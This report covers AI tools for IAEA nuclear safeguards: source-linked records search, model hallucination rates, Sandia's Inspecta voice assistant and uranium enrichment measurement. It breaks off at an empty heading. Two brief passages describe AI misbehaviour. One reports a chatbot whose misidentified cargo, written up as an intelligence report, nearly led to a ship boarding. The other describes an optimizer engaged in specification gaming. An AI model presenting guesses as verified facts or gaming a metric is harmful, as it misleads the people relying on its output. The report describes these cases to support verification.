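Every figure in an answer should link to the page and document version it came from. If the page lists forty cylinders, the link should also highlight the row and column, because the cited page could contain the number but for a different cylinder. For a calculated figure such as material unaccounted for (MUF), the link should open the calculation, which should link to the source of each input.

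The model shouldn't retype the numbers if software can copy them from the stored record. A simple program can then compare each figure in the answer with the cited entry and block any that don't match. This check catches invented and altered numbers but not misread scans, because the wrong number is already in the stored text. It also can't establish that the stored page is genuine, which is what digital signatures are for.

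In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara propose a similar arrangement at Idaho National Laboratory for drafting reactor safety reports. They are concerned that a language model may write text that the applicant's documents don't support. In their design, the software retrieves the evidence before the model writes, and the chain of evidence remains the authoritative source whatever the model produces.

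The links also have to stay in the answer when someone copies it into a report. In 2026 the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report about nuclear weapons components, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story comes from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting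 ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

It isn't clear whether the chatbot invented the identification or misread a real document. Either way, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it put the chatbot's answer into a format that readers associate with checked intelligence. The people planning the operation apparently had no quick way to see the basis for the claim. A safeguards inspector could do the same thing by accident, by asking an assistant what a shipment contains and then having it draft the inspection report. If the draft keeps the links to its sources, a colleague in Vienna can check the claim against the shipping paper.

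### How often models guess

Some current models guess far more often than others when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, asks them factual questions on many subjects without giving them any documents. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

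The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all its answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test despite this rate. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers. A model that gets only 45 right but has a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and declines to answer 53 times. The second model may be better for an inspector, because searching manually after a refusal takes a few minutes, while a wrong answer can end up in the file.

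These figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate of 59% may not mean it is worse than GPT-6 Astra, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in October, dropping questions that had become too easy or were already public and adding new ones. The models change too. In November, Google replaced Argon in its Gemini app with a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon (Constantin, 2026). The IAEA would need to know exactly which model its assistant runs on before it could make much use of any published rate.

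Even then, the rate wouldn't predict how often a records assistant is wrong, because the closed-book test measures recall. When the search has supplied the right passage, the model doesn't need to recall anything, and its errors come from reading the wrong row or confusing kilograms of uranium with kilograms of uranium-235.

When the right passage is missing, the situation is closer to the test, with two differences. The instruction to answer only from the passages should make the model guess less. But a guess is much less likely to be right, because the IAEA keeps its safeguards records confidential and a commercial model should never have seen them in training.

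A hypothetical example shows how search errors and reading errors combine. Suppose inspectors ask 1,000 questions, the search finds the right passage for 950 of them, and the model misreads 2% of those passages, giving 19 wrong answers. If the model also guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 50 questions, it adds about 30 more, for a total of 49. A more cautious model that guesses wrongly on only 4% of them adds two, for a total of 21. If a better search misses only ten passages, the totals fall to about 26 for the first model and 20 for the cautious one. Choosing a cautious model therefore matters much more when the search is poor. With a good search, most of the remaining errors are misreadings.

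Public test results give some indication of how well AI models read documents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test in which models answer professional questions from 100 supplied documents. The documents total 4,592 pages, with evidence spread over text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. The leading model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks.

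This marking is strict. If a task had 13 criteria and a model met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about a third of such tasks. The tested model may therefore have got most of the details right. But a single error can also spoil a material balance. In the example, one wrong receipt raised the MUF from 150 kg to 1,650 kg.

### What exists so far

The IAEA already runs a large search and collection tool, the Open-Source Information System (OSIS), but it covers public information. According to Parada and colleagues, OSIS continuously collects material from the web. Analysts review and tag the material, then keep the useful documents in a library. They use publications, for example, to check whether a state's research matches the nuclear activities it has declared.

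The IAEA has also built prototypes that add machine learning to OSIS. They rank new documents by predicted relevance and sort them by the part of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern. The Oak Ridge report suggests retrieval-augmented generation as a way to help the analysts but gives no test results.

*Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards* presents five techniques that were under development at three US national laboratories (Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest) when people still did most of the processing by hand. One extracts tables from documents, and is probably the closest of the five to what accounting records need. Its developers built it as part of work on nuclear physics data, so it would need new tests on shipping papers and inventory lists.

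A team at Argonne National Laboratory tested language models on a narrower task, identifying geographic locations in public text. Its paper, *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, lists ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation among the difficulties. For example, "Columbia" could mean a fuel plant in South Carolina or a power reactor in Washington State. The team checked the models' output against authoritative geographic data and kept people involved in the process. It concluded that the models could speed up the analysis considerably but that their answers needed systematic verification.

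The same confusion could cause a records assistant to retrieve the wrong plant's file. It is easier to prevent in a records search because accounting reports identify facilities by code, and the software can require the code to match.

The IAEA has since made an agreement with Atomic Canyon, a Californian company that makes AI search tools for the nuclear industry. NEI Magazine reports that the agreement covers the IAEA's unclassified information, including publications, and that the company can use IAEA data to refine its models. Atomic Canyon trained its first product, Neutron, on millions of pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A tool like this could help an inspector find the right paragraph in a safeguards manual, but it would not have the plant's accounts or the last inspection report, which are confidential.

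Very little is public about using language models to search nuclear accounting records. Sandia's Inspecta project includes question answering for inspectors on site, but as of 2026 there appear to be no published figures on how often any assistant misreads an inventory change report or overlooks an old discrepancy. Confidentiality is probably a large part of the reason. Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets, so it can't freely share real files with outside researchers.

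Researchers could get around this by writing several years of reports for a fictional plant, with corrections, bad scans and a few contradictory letters. They would also record the right answer to each test question. Some questions should have no answer in the file, to test whether the assistant guesses.

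## Using a voice assistant inside a facility

Inside a plant, an inspector may be wearing gloves and a respirator, with a seal in one hand and nowhere to put a laptop. A voice assistant could let the inspector take notes or look up records without typing. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, began work in 2021 on one called Inspecta, which runs on a phone. Sandia has published the design in detail, up to October 2024, but the published tests all took place in laboratories. The design is now out of date because phones can run much better speech and language models than they could then.

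### Why Sandia started with seals

To set the requirements, Smartt and colleagues took a list of inspection tasks from the IAEA's Safeguards Manual and searched four IAEA documents (two workshop reports and two development plans) for known difficulties. They also asked their eight experts to name the most troublesome tasks and the ones inspectors might trust a machine to do.

One example is checking spent fuel in a pool. An inspector on a bridge over the water looks through a device that shows the fuel's faint glow and calls out what is there. A second inspector records this on a map, much as a voice assistant would. The inspectors' eyes get tired, writing is awkward in protective equipment, and the second inspector can write down the wrong thing.

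The experts often named fuel checks, camera footage and seals. Sandia picked seals, and *Inspecta Annual Technical Report* (Smartt, Coram and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Other projects were already working on camera footage and on floating robots for fuel pools, the technology for checking seals was fairly mature, and a mock seal inspection is much easier to set up in a laboratory than a mock fuel pool. These are sensible reasons for a prototype, but they don't show that an assistant would save inspectors the most time on seals.

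The seal is a small metal cup with a number stamped on it, attached to a container by a wire. The IAEA verifies about 15,000 of these seals a year, according to Shoman, Williams and colleagues in *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections*. An inspector compares the numbers on the seal and the container with a paper list, looks for signs of tampering and pulls on the wire to make sure it holds.

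Inspectors can't fully verify this type of seal on site, so they replace a small sample and send the old seals to headquarters. A matching number shows only that the container has a seal with the right number, which could be a good copy.

### One seal check, step by step

*Inspecta Technical Report* (Smartt, Elliott and colleagues, 2024) describes a check in which the phone app already contains the list of seals and containers when the inspector arrives.

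The microphone runs continuously, but the app keeps only about two seconds of sound in temporary memory and constantly overwrites it. A very small model checks this sound for speech. When it detects speech, a second model estimates the probability that someone said the wake phrase, "Hey Inspecta". Sandia trained the second model on about 100,000 synthetic recordings of the phrase, mixed with background noise.

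**Speech to text.** Wav2vec2, a speech recognition model from Meta, then turns the inspector's words into text until the speech stops.

The app compares the transcribed speech with a list of permitted commands using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. If the model writes "start seel examination", the text is one change away from "start seal examination" and six away from "pause seal examination", so the app starts the check. If no command is close enough, the app treats the words as a question and searches its documents for an answer.

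This tolerance for misspelling works for a small set of commands that look very different from one another. Item numbers must match exactly, as in a records search.

The inspector points the camera at the container's number, and the app loads the list of seals for that container. The inspector then points the camera at a seal, and one model finds the text while another reads the characters. Sandia chose live video because stamped metal has little contrast, so inspectors might have had to retake single photographs repeatedly. With video, they can turn the seal until the software reads it. The phone processes about seven frames a second.

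Shoman and colleagues accepted a seal number only if it exactly matched one on the list and the model's confidence score was at least 0.85. The October 2024 report gives a threshold of 0.80. After a match, the app shows a message and marks the item as examined. It also saves the reading so a person can review it later.

Live video gives the software many chances to find a false match. Suppose the list says 10473 but the seal on the container is 10478, and in 1% of frames the software misreads the 8 as a 3 with a score high enough to be accepted. It processes 70 frames in ten seconds, so if the misreadings are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 50%. The app could require the same reading in several frames, but a scratch or a reflection may cause the same mistake in all of them. It is safer to show the inspector the picture next to the number and ask for confirmation.

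Another problem is that the app marks a seal "examined" after reading its numbers, even if the inspector hasn't pulled on the wire or looked for damage. Separate marks for the number, the wire and the seal's body would show if the inspector skipped a step.

### What the tests measured

*Inspecta 1.0* (Shoman, Honnold and colleagues, 2023) describes a live demonstration from December 2022. The user held down a button to speak because the wake word had not yet been added. After about 30 minutes of training, the user examined all four seals in the area in less than 30 seconds, and the app made no false matches. Glare sometimes delayed the reading. The software also couldn't read rotated characters, which is inconvenient when a stiff wire holds the seal at an angle. In a dictated note, the app wrote "voiced" instead of "voice" and saved the mistake.

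Reading four out of four seals correctly is encouraging, but an app that failed on half of all seals would still have a 6% chance of doing so. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, Sandia would need about 300 correct readings in a row. Even a 1% error rate would mean about 150 errors a year if the IAEA used the app on all 15,000 seals.

The 2022 and 2024 technical reports give no word or character error rates. The table shows how far each function had progressed by October 2024.

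| Function | Laboratory result | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading seal numbers | Four of four in the 2022 demonstration | Tamper detection; a response to a seal on the wrong container |
| Spoken commands and notes | Worked in the 2022 demonstration, with one wrong word in a note | Tests with other accents and languages |
| Scanning documents | 30–40 seconds a page | A link to the question-answering function |
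| Answering questions | Mixed results on the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* | Nuclear vocabulary |
| Robot | Found a marked drum and touched it | Lining up the camera with a seal; pulling the wire |

The seal reader has gone furthest. Sandia passed the technology to a separate project that is adapting it for the IAEA's own seal-reading equipment.

### Why everything ran on the phone

Sandia ruled out Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri because they sent speech to company servers. Many nuclear facilities ban wireless connections, and thick walls can block the signal. Inspection data is also confidential, and *Inspecta 1.0* (Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues, 2022) says safeguards agreements would probably require it to stay on the device.

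Sandia used a phone, the Google Pixel 6, because phones already have a camera, microphone, speaker and screen, and some existing seal readers are modified phones with antennas grounded to prevent communication. Sandia reduced the numerical precision of its models to make them run faster.

Working offline limited the choice of models. In 2024 Smartt and colleagues judged that retrieval-augmented generation with a large language model was not yet feasible on a phone, so to answer questions they used one small model to find relevant passages and another to pick out the answer. Even the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, was quite large.

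The app correctly gave the *Glossary*'s wording when asked to define a significant quantity. It did worse on questions with more nuclear jargon. The team rewrote parts of the *Glossary* to help, but the answers became more complete and less correct, with high confidence scores. An inspector would probably have trusted these answers more than the earlier ones.

### What the robot added

In September 2022 Sandia acquired Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics with a camera in its arm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Robotics to Support International Nuclear Safeguards*, Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues (2024) expected the robot to reduce inspectors' radiation exposure, photograph places that are hard to reach and take over repetitive work. In some German storage facilities, for example, spent fuel casks stand so close together that inspectors can reach the seals only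 from a crane or bridge.

In *Inspecta 1.0*, Kakish, Williams and colleagues (2023) planned for Spot to find a container, grip its seal, read the number, send it to the phone and pull on the seal, all while escorted by the plant's staff. By October 2024, Spot could wander around a test area until it found a drum with a marker on it, walk up to it and touch it. In a separate demonstration, software identified drums and seals in the arm camera's pictures.

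Spot couldn't yet detect which way a seal was facing, so it couldn't line up its camera or grip the seal reliably. Software has difficulty detecting the orientation of metal cup seals because they are small, round and all one colour. Many depth cameras also have errors about as large as the seal.

The robot may be more useful for other jobs. An IAEA presentation at a July 2024 conference covered three possible uses for four-legged robots: examining seals, reading and counting containers, and taking gamma-ray measurements of uranium hexafluoride cylinders. Berkeley Lab's *Researchers Demonstrate Robotic Inspection for Nuclear Safeguards* shows another Spot carrying a set of sensors. The robot doesn't need to grip anything to carry a detector along a row of cylinders, but someone still has to confirm which cylinder each measurement belongs to.

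Spot's link to the phone also undermines one of Inspecta's main design choices. Kakish and colleagues connected the two by Wi-Fi, which a plant that bans wireless signals would presumably not allow. An inspector could instead give Spot commands directly and copy the results to the phone by cable afterwards.

### What newer models change

Small language models now run on ordinary phones without a network. With one, an inspector could say "this one's wire is loose" instead of a fixed command, and ask questions about the plant's documents in several languages. The most capable models still need a data centre, so an offline assistant will remain weaker than the ones inspectors use at their desks.

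Newer speech and language models make different mistakes from Inspecta's models. When Inspecta's speech model makes an error, the result often looks like a misspelling. Newer speech models that generate text much as a language model does can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said. A language model can also make up an answer to a question, while Inspecta's question-answering model can only copy words from a passage, though it may copy the wrong ones. A newer assistant should therefore keep Inspecta's exact matching of numbers and its fixed list of permitted actions, with the language model only choosing from that list.

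Wake-word detection has improved too, at least according to companies that sell voice software. Inspecta's 2024 version is based on the open-source library openWakeWord. LiveKit reports that openWakeWord recognised the wake word 69% of the time and switched on by mistake 8.5 times an hour, or 68 times in an eight-hour day. LiveKit's own library recognised it 86% of the time and switched on by mistake 0.08 times an hour, or less than once in an eight-hour day. Sandia trained its own wake phrase for Inspecta, so Inspecta's figures could be better or worse than those LiveKit reports for openWakeWord.

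### Noise, respirators and accents

*Improve Wake Word Accuracy and Performance in Production* reports that Picovoice's product detected 97.3% of wake words from speakers with various accents, with one false activation in ten hours. Sandia had named this product as a possible replacement for its own wake word system. In Picovoice's test, the speech was ten times as powerful as the background noise. The ratio could easily be lower in a hall with pumps or fans running, especially if the phone is hanging from the inspector's belt.

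A button is more reliable than a wake word in a loud room, and it leaves no doubt about when the assistant is recording. The 2022 version used a button on the screen, but touchscreens are hard to operate in thick gloves. A large physical switch would be better, but it has to be where a thumb can reach it, because during a seal check the inspector has the seal in one hand and the phone in the other.

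Respirators muffle consonants, which often distinguish one number from another. "Five" and "nine" have the same vowel, which is why pilots say "niner". A microphone inside the mask would help if the plant's safety staff allow it. The IAEA should test the assistant next to running machinery, with people reading item numbers aloud in the masks inspectors will wear.

Inspectors come from many countries, so a voice assistant needs to understand a range of accents. Sandia trained and tested Inspecta on American English, and Shoman and colleagues tested their robot's voice control on recordings of their own team. They chose Wav2vec2 partly because it performs well after training on as little as an hour of speech, so adapting it to a particular accent may be practical. Inspectors could also test the assistant before a trip by reading it a page of item numbers, and anyone with a high error rate could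 use the camera or keyboard for numbers instead.

### From a misheard digit to a wrong record

Suppose a store has 100 cylinders, numbered 10400 to 10499. An inspector finds a loose seal wire on cylinder 10459 and says "cylinder one zero four five nine, seal wire loose" through a respirator. The speech model transcribes the last digit as a five. The app finds 10455 on its list, so it accepts the number and saves the note under the wrong cylinder.

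In Vienna, a colleague reads the note and arranges a new measurement of 10455, which turns out to be fine. The record for 10459 still shows an intact seal, so the team may decide not to measure it at the next inspection, even though someone could have opened it and removed material.

Read-back lets the inspector correct a wrong entry before the app saves it. For example, the assistant says "cylinder one zero four five five, seal wire loose" and waits. The inspector checks the number on the cylinder, says "no" and gives the correct one. Spot's voice control already repeats each command aloud so that the user can cancel it before the robot moves.

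A rough calculation shows how much each check contributes. It assumes that the speech model gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, that inspectors dictate 300 five-digit numbers during a visit, and that they notice nine out of ten wrong read-backs. The chance of getting all five digits right is 0.99^5, or about 95%. The list catches any error in the first three digits, because every cylinder's number starts with 104, but not errors that affect only the last two.

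| Stage | Wrong numbers remaining |
|---|---|
| After speech recognition | About 15 |
| After checking against the list | About 6 |
| After read-back | Fewer than 1 |

Read-back is less reliable when the inspector can't hear it properly. The assistant can mistake a spoken "five" for "nine", and the inspector can mishear the read-back in the same way, so the screen should also show the number in large digits. An inspector who has approved fifty correct read-backs may approve the next one without listening. Requiring confirmation for every time check or page turn would make this worse, so the assistant should read back only what goes into the record.

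It is even better to scan the cylinder's label first than to speak its number. The app can then attach the spoken note to that cylinder and show the photograph beside it. The inspector can still say the number as a check, and the app can block the note from being saved if the scanned and spoken numbers differ. The IAEA could also add a check digit to the numbers on its own seals, as on a bank card. This extra digit is calculated from the others and reveals any single wrong digit.

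### Whether the operator will let it in

The operator has reasons to object to a phone that can photograph equipment and record conversations. The IAEA already has cameras in many plants, but each covers an agreed area. An inspector can point a phone at anything, including a process the company wants to keep secret from competitors. In 2022, Smartt and colleagues expected the permitted devices to vary from site to site and used software that could run on several kinds.

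Operators accept roaming cameras in some circumstances. The Sellafield nuclear site in England began trials with the robot Spot in 2021 and was using it for inspection in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Sellafield trials robot swabbing tech*. But Sellafield runs the robot itself and can decide what happens to the pictures, whereas pictures from an IAEA device go to the agency in Vienna.

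False activations make the microphone harder to accept. Inspecta normally discards what it records before the wake word, but a false activation makes it process a longer recording, which could include a private conversation between the escort and a colleague. Based on LiveKit's figure for openWakeWord, false activations could happen dozens of times a day. A physical switch that disconnects the microphone would be easier to explain to the plant's security staff than a promise that audio is only held temporarily.

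The IAEA could also offer a device with its antennas disabled and software that saves only the part of each picture around a seal or label. The operator could review the pictures for commercial secrets before the inspectors leave, as long as the operator can't delete or alter any of them. If the two sides disagree about a picture, they could leave it at the plant under an IAEA seal. The device would still need the IAEA's approval as inspection equipment.

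Inspectors have reason to be careful about speaking aloud, because the operator's escort is standing next to them. If an inspector dictates "possible tampering on 10459", the operator learns what the inspectors suspect before they have decided what to do. The assistant can also reveal which item has been selected by reading out the next entry on the sampling list. Inspectors should listen to the assistant through an earpiece and type their suspicions, even if that means taking off a glove.

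## Measuring uranium enrichment

After confirming a cylinder's number, inspectors have to find out what is in it. They weigh it to get the mass of uranium hexafluoride, which is about 68% uranium, and measure gamma rays through the steel to get the enrichment. Multiplying the mass of uranium by the enrichment gives the mass of uranium-235. The gamma-ray measurement takes a few minutes and doesn't require opening the cylinder, but the result depends on numbers that someone enters by hand, including the thickness of the steel.

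### How the enrichment meter works

Each gram of uranium-235 emits about 43,000 gamma rays a second with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). An inspector holds a detector against the cylinder. A metal collar (a collimator) around the detector lets in gamma rays only from the patch of the cylinder directly in front of it. Software counts the gamma rays at 186 keV.

Uranium absorbs its own gamma rays, and the method depends on this. Smith, in *The Measurement of Uranium Enrichment*, a chapter of a Los Alamos manual from 1991, adds up the contributions from each layer of material. If E is the enrichment, ρ the density of the uranium, L the average distance a gamma ray travels before the material stops it, and D the depth of the material, then

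count rate ∝ E × ρ × L × (1 − e^(−D/L))

Denser material contains more uranium but stops gamma rays sooner, so ρ × L is the same for any piece of a given compound. When D is seven times L, the bracket is 0.999, so adding more material makes almost no difference and the count rate is proportional to enrichment alone. Specialists call such a sample "infinitely thick", though 1.43 cm of solid uranium hexafluoride is enough.

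To turn the count rate into an enrichment, the software uses

E = K × R × F × e^(μt)

R is the count rate at 186 keV after subtracting the background. K is a calibration constant, which inspectors get by measuring a sample of known enrichment. F corrects for the compound and is 1.02 if they calibrate with uranium oxide powder (U3O8) and then measure uranium hexafluoride. The last factor corrects for the gamma rays that the wall absorbs, where t is the wall's thickness and μ is the steel's attenuation coefficient. If the calibration sample was also behind steel, t is the difference between the two thicknesses.

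The physics of measuring uranium enrichment is old and settled. *Nondestructive Assay of Nuclear Materials for Safeguards and Security* (Geist, Santi and Swinhoe, 2024), a revision of the Los Alamos manual, keeps the basic principles and updates the instruments and analysis methods.

However, the method mainly measures the outer layer of the material. L is 2 mm in solid uranium hexafluoride, so about 63% of the signal comes from the outermost 2 mm. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns in its guide to the method that this layer must be representative of everything in the container. An operator could in principle hide depleted uranium behind a layer with the declared enrichment, and even a perfect analysis of the spectrum would not reveal it. The material must also fill the area in front of the detector, because a gap lowers the result. If it doesn't, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measurement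 of 235U Fraction Using Enrichment Meter Principle*, an industry standard, requires a correction.

### Sodium iodide, cadmium zinc telluride and germanium

A detector records a spectrum, which is a count of gamma rays at each energy. Detectors differ mainly in how sharply they separate energies. In a sodium iodide detector the 186 keV peak is about 20 keV wide, so it merges with weaker uranium-235 peaks at 163, 202 and 205 keV. Sodium iodide is robust and works at room temperature. Germanium gives peaks around 1 keV wide but needs liquid nitrogen or an electric cooler. Cadmium zinc telluride is between the two in sharpness and needs no cooling.

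The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists how accurate each measurement method should be under normal working conditions. Most of its values for cylinders come from over 30 years of comparisons between inspectors' measurements and declared values. The table gives one standard deviation as a percentage of the result, for low-enriched uranium behind 12.5 mm of steel and natural uranium behind 16 mm.

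| Detector | Low-enriched: random | Low-enriched: systematic | Low-enriched: total | Natural: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium iodide, HM-5 handheld | 6.0% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Sodium iodide, larger crystal | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Lanthanum bromide | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.1% | – |
| Cadmium zinc telluride | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Germanium, liquid nitrogen | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 10.2% |
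| Germanium, electrically cooled | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 6.1% |

A random error changes from one measurement to the next, while a systematic error, such as a poor calibration, affects every measurement in the same way. The germanium detector with the sharpest peaks does no better here than the larger sodium iodide crystal. The germanium detector's crystal sits well back behind a narrow opening, which probably limits how many gamma rays reach it.

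The IAEA forecast the cadmium zinc telluride figures from laboratory tests and limited field tests of a small crystal. The agency is now adopting a larger instrument, the M400 from the American company H3D, as its main tool for measuring enrichment in the field. IAEA staff explain in *Large-Volume Cadmium Zinc Telluride Modules for Safeguards Verification* that they wanted to replace an assortment of detectors with one that takes little training to use, and that only the M400 had met their requirements.

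### One millimetre of steel

Inspectors usually measure the thickness of a cylinder's steel wall with an ultrasonic gauge, which times a pulse of sound as it travels through the steel and back. If a cylinder contains uranium enriched to 5.0% and its wall is 12.7 mm thick, but the inspector enters 11.7 mm, the software corrects for too little steel and the measured enrichment comes out below 5.0%.

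The size of the underestimate depends on μ, and published values differ. Smith gives 0.144 cm² per gram, or 1.12 per cm at a density of 7.8 grams per cm³. The IAEA uses 1.21 per cm. For its small cadmium zinc telluride detector, it adds a further correction because many gamma rays cross the wall at an angle and pass through more steel.

| Coefficient | Error from 1 mm | A 5.0% cylinder reads |
|---|---|---|
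| 1.12 per cm | −10.6% | 4.47% |
| 1.21 per cm | −11.4% | 4.43% |
| 1.21 per cm, with the angle correction | −12.2% | 4.39% |

All three coefficients give about 4.4% or 4.5%, so the choice hardly matters for a 1 mm mistake. It matters far more for the whole wall. If inspectors calibrate on a sample with no steel in front of it and then measure through 12.5 mm, the correction factor is 4.1 with the first coefficient, 4.5 with the second and 5.2 with the third. An assistant should therefore never combine a coefficient from one document with a calibration from another. *Attenuation of a Non-parallel Beam of Gamma Radiation by Thick Shielding*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, deals with the same problem for sodium iodide detectors.

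An AI assistant should also recalculate rules of thumb before repeating them. Smith states that a 10% change in the wall thickness of a 30B cylinder, the common type for low-enriched uranium, shifts the enrichment result by 12%. The formula behind that figure seems to be missing a factor for the thickness. Ten per cent of a 12.7 mm wall is 1.27 mm, which gives a shift of about 14% with Smith's coefficient.

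For the cylinder in the example, which holds 1,540 kg of uranium, a reading of 4.43% would look like nearly 9 kg of missing uranium-235. An assistant could catch the mistake from the cylinder type. A 30B has a nominal wall thickness of 12.7 mm, so an entry of 11.7 mm is 8% below that, and the assistant should ask for another gauge reading. It shouldn't replace the inspector's number with the nominal one, because real walls vary. If this wall were 11.7 mm thick, the substitution would raise the result by about 13%.

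The assistant also shouldn't tell the inspector that an extra millimetre would make the result match the declaration, even though this is easy to calculate. The inspector may then stop measuring as soon as the gauge shows that value, which would benefit the operator if the uranium really is at 4.4%.

A wrong cylinder type is a more serious error than a mistyped thickness. The larger 48X has a nominal wall thickness of five-eighths of an inch, or 15.9 mm. If the assistant uses that value for a 30B, a cylinder at 5.0% enrichment reads 7.3%, which an inspector would surely question. But if the operator declares a 30B at 5.0% and fills it with uranium at 3.4%, the reading would be 5.0%. The measurement would match the declaration even though nearly 25 kg of uranium-235 was missing. If the assistant applies the wrong type to a whole list of cylinders, the error shifts every result.

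A 30B cylinder is 30 inches across and a 48X is 48 inches, so anyone standing next to the cylinder can tell which it is. The assistant should show the cylinder type, wall material and wall thickness on the same screen as the result, along with a photograph of the cylinder's data plate. The material matters because some small cylinders are made of Monel, a nickel alloy that absorbs gamma rays differently from steel.

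### Choosing which parts of the detector to use

Software that checks inputs does not change the measurement itself. Some researchers are trying to improve the measurement by using machine learning to select better data from the detector, while keeping the physics-based analysis.

The M400 has four crystals, each with 121 pixels, and it estimates how deep in the crystal each gamma ray interacted. Dividing the depth into 50 layers gives 24,200 small volumes, or voxels. Some voxels produce sharper peaks than others. Leaving out those with the least sharp peaks improves the spectrum but also discards counts, and there are far too many combinations of voxels to try them all.

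*Data-driven performance optimization of gamma spectrometers with many channels* (Vavrek, Parrilla and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to narrow the search. The software describes each voxel's spectrum as a mixture of a few basic shapes and groups voxels with similar mixtures. It then tries combinations of groups and keeps the best-scoring one. In a 49-minute measurement of highly enriched uranium, the best combination kept only 24% of the counts, yet the uncertainty in the height of the 186 keV peak fell from 2.36% to 0.83%.

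Much of that gain came from a closer match between the peak and the curve the software fitted to it. When the team calculated the peak's area directly, the uncertainty fell from 2.47% to 1.57%, a smaller improvement. They warn about specification gaming, in which a program raises its score without achieving what its users wanted. Here, the program can reject good voxels because their peaks don't fit the chosen curve. A much simpler method, which ranks the depth layers and adds them from best to worst, reached an uncertainty of 1.07%. It generally runs in seconds, while the machine-learning search takes hours.

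A second paper, *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (Vavrek, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025), connected the search to GEM, the program the IAEA uses to calculate enrichment. Six US national laboratories each supplied 30-minute measurements from its own M400 detector. The team calibrated each detector with a uranium oxide sample enriched to 4.46%, then used it to measure another enriched to 1.942%. The stated uncertainty fell by 12–26%, averaging 20%.

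The selected voxels also reached the uncertainty of the full 30-minute measurement about ten times faster on average. For an inspector who measures for five minutes, the average gain was smaller, at about fourfold. The gain is larger for long measurements because most of their uncertainty comes from the imperfect fit, so extra time barely helps the unimproved detector.

The paper gives each detector's results, so readers can compare the stated uncertainties with the actual errors. The last two columns below show each error divided by its stated uncertainty.

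| Detector | All voxels | Selected voxels | Error ÷ uncertainty, all | Error ÷ uncertainty, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven | 1.974 ± 0.020 | 1.959 ± 0.018 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Idaho | 1.935 ± 0.020 | 1.937 ± 0.015 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Los Alamos | 1.951 ± 0.020 | 2.004 ± 0.016 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Oak Ridge | 1.938 ± 0.019 | 1.950 ± 0.014 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pacific Northwest | 1.956 ± 0.021 | 1.962 ± 0.018 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
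| Sandia | 1.875 ± 0.021 | 1.901 ± 0.016 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Three results moved closer to the true value and three moved away. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.031 before the selection and 0.032 after it, so the selection reduced the reported uncertainties without making the results more accurate. Six detectors are too few to be conclusive, and Vavrek and colleagues see no obvious bias and treat Los Alamos as an outlier. But in an inspection, a result like that would make a correct declaration appear wrong by almost four standard deviations.

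The best selection for the Brookhaven detector came from assigning depth layers to groups at random, which makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to the machine learning.

The samples were laboratory standards, and a steel cylinder adds errors that voxel selection can't reduce. The published formulas behind the IAEA's forecast for the small cadmium zinc telluride detector show how large these errors are. A 5% sample gives about 160 counts a second at 186 keV without steel, and about 31 through 12.5 mm of steel. After five minutes, the counting uncertainty through the steel is 2.2%. The IAEA allows 1.5% for the gauge's measurement of the wall, so the combined random uncertainty is 2.7%. If better voxel selection cut the counting uncertainty by a fifth, the total would fall only to 2.3%. Measuring for 20 minutes instead would lower it to 1.9%.

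Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built a prototype sensor that measures the enrichment of uranium hexafluoride gas without machine learning. Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026) reported in January that the sensor would soon be tested at an IAEA-linked centre in the UK.

### Replacing the physics-based analysis

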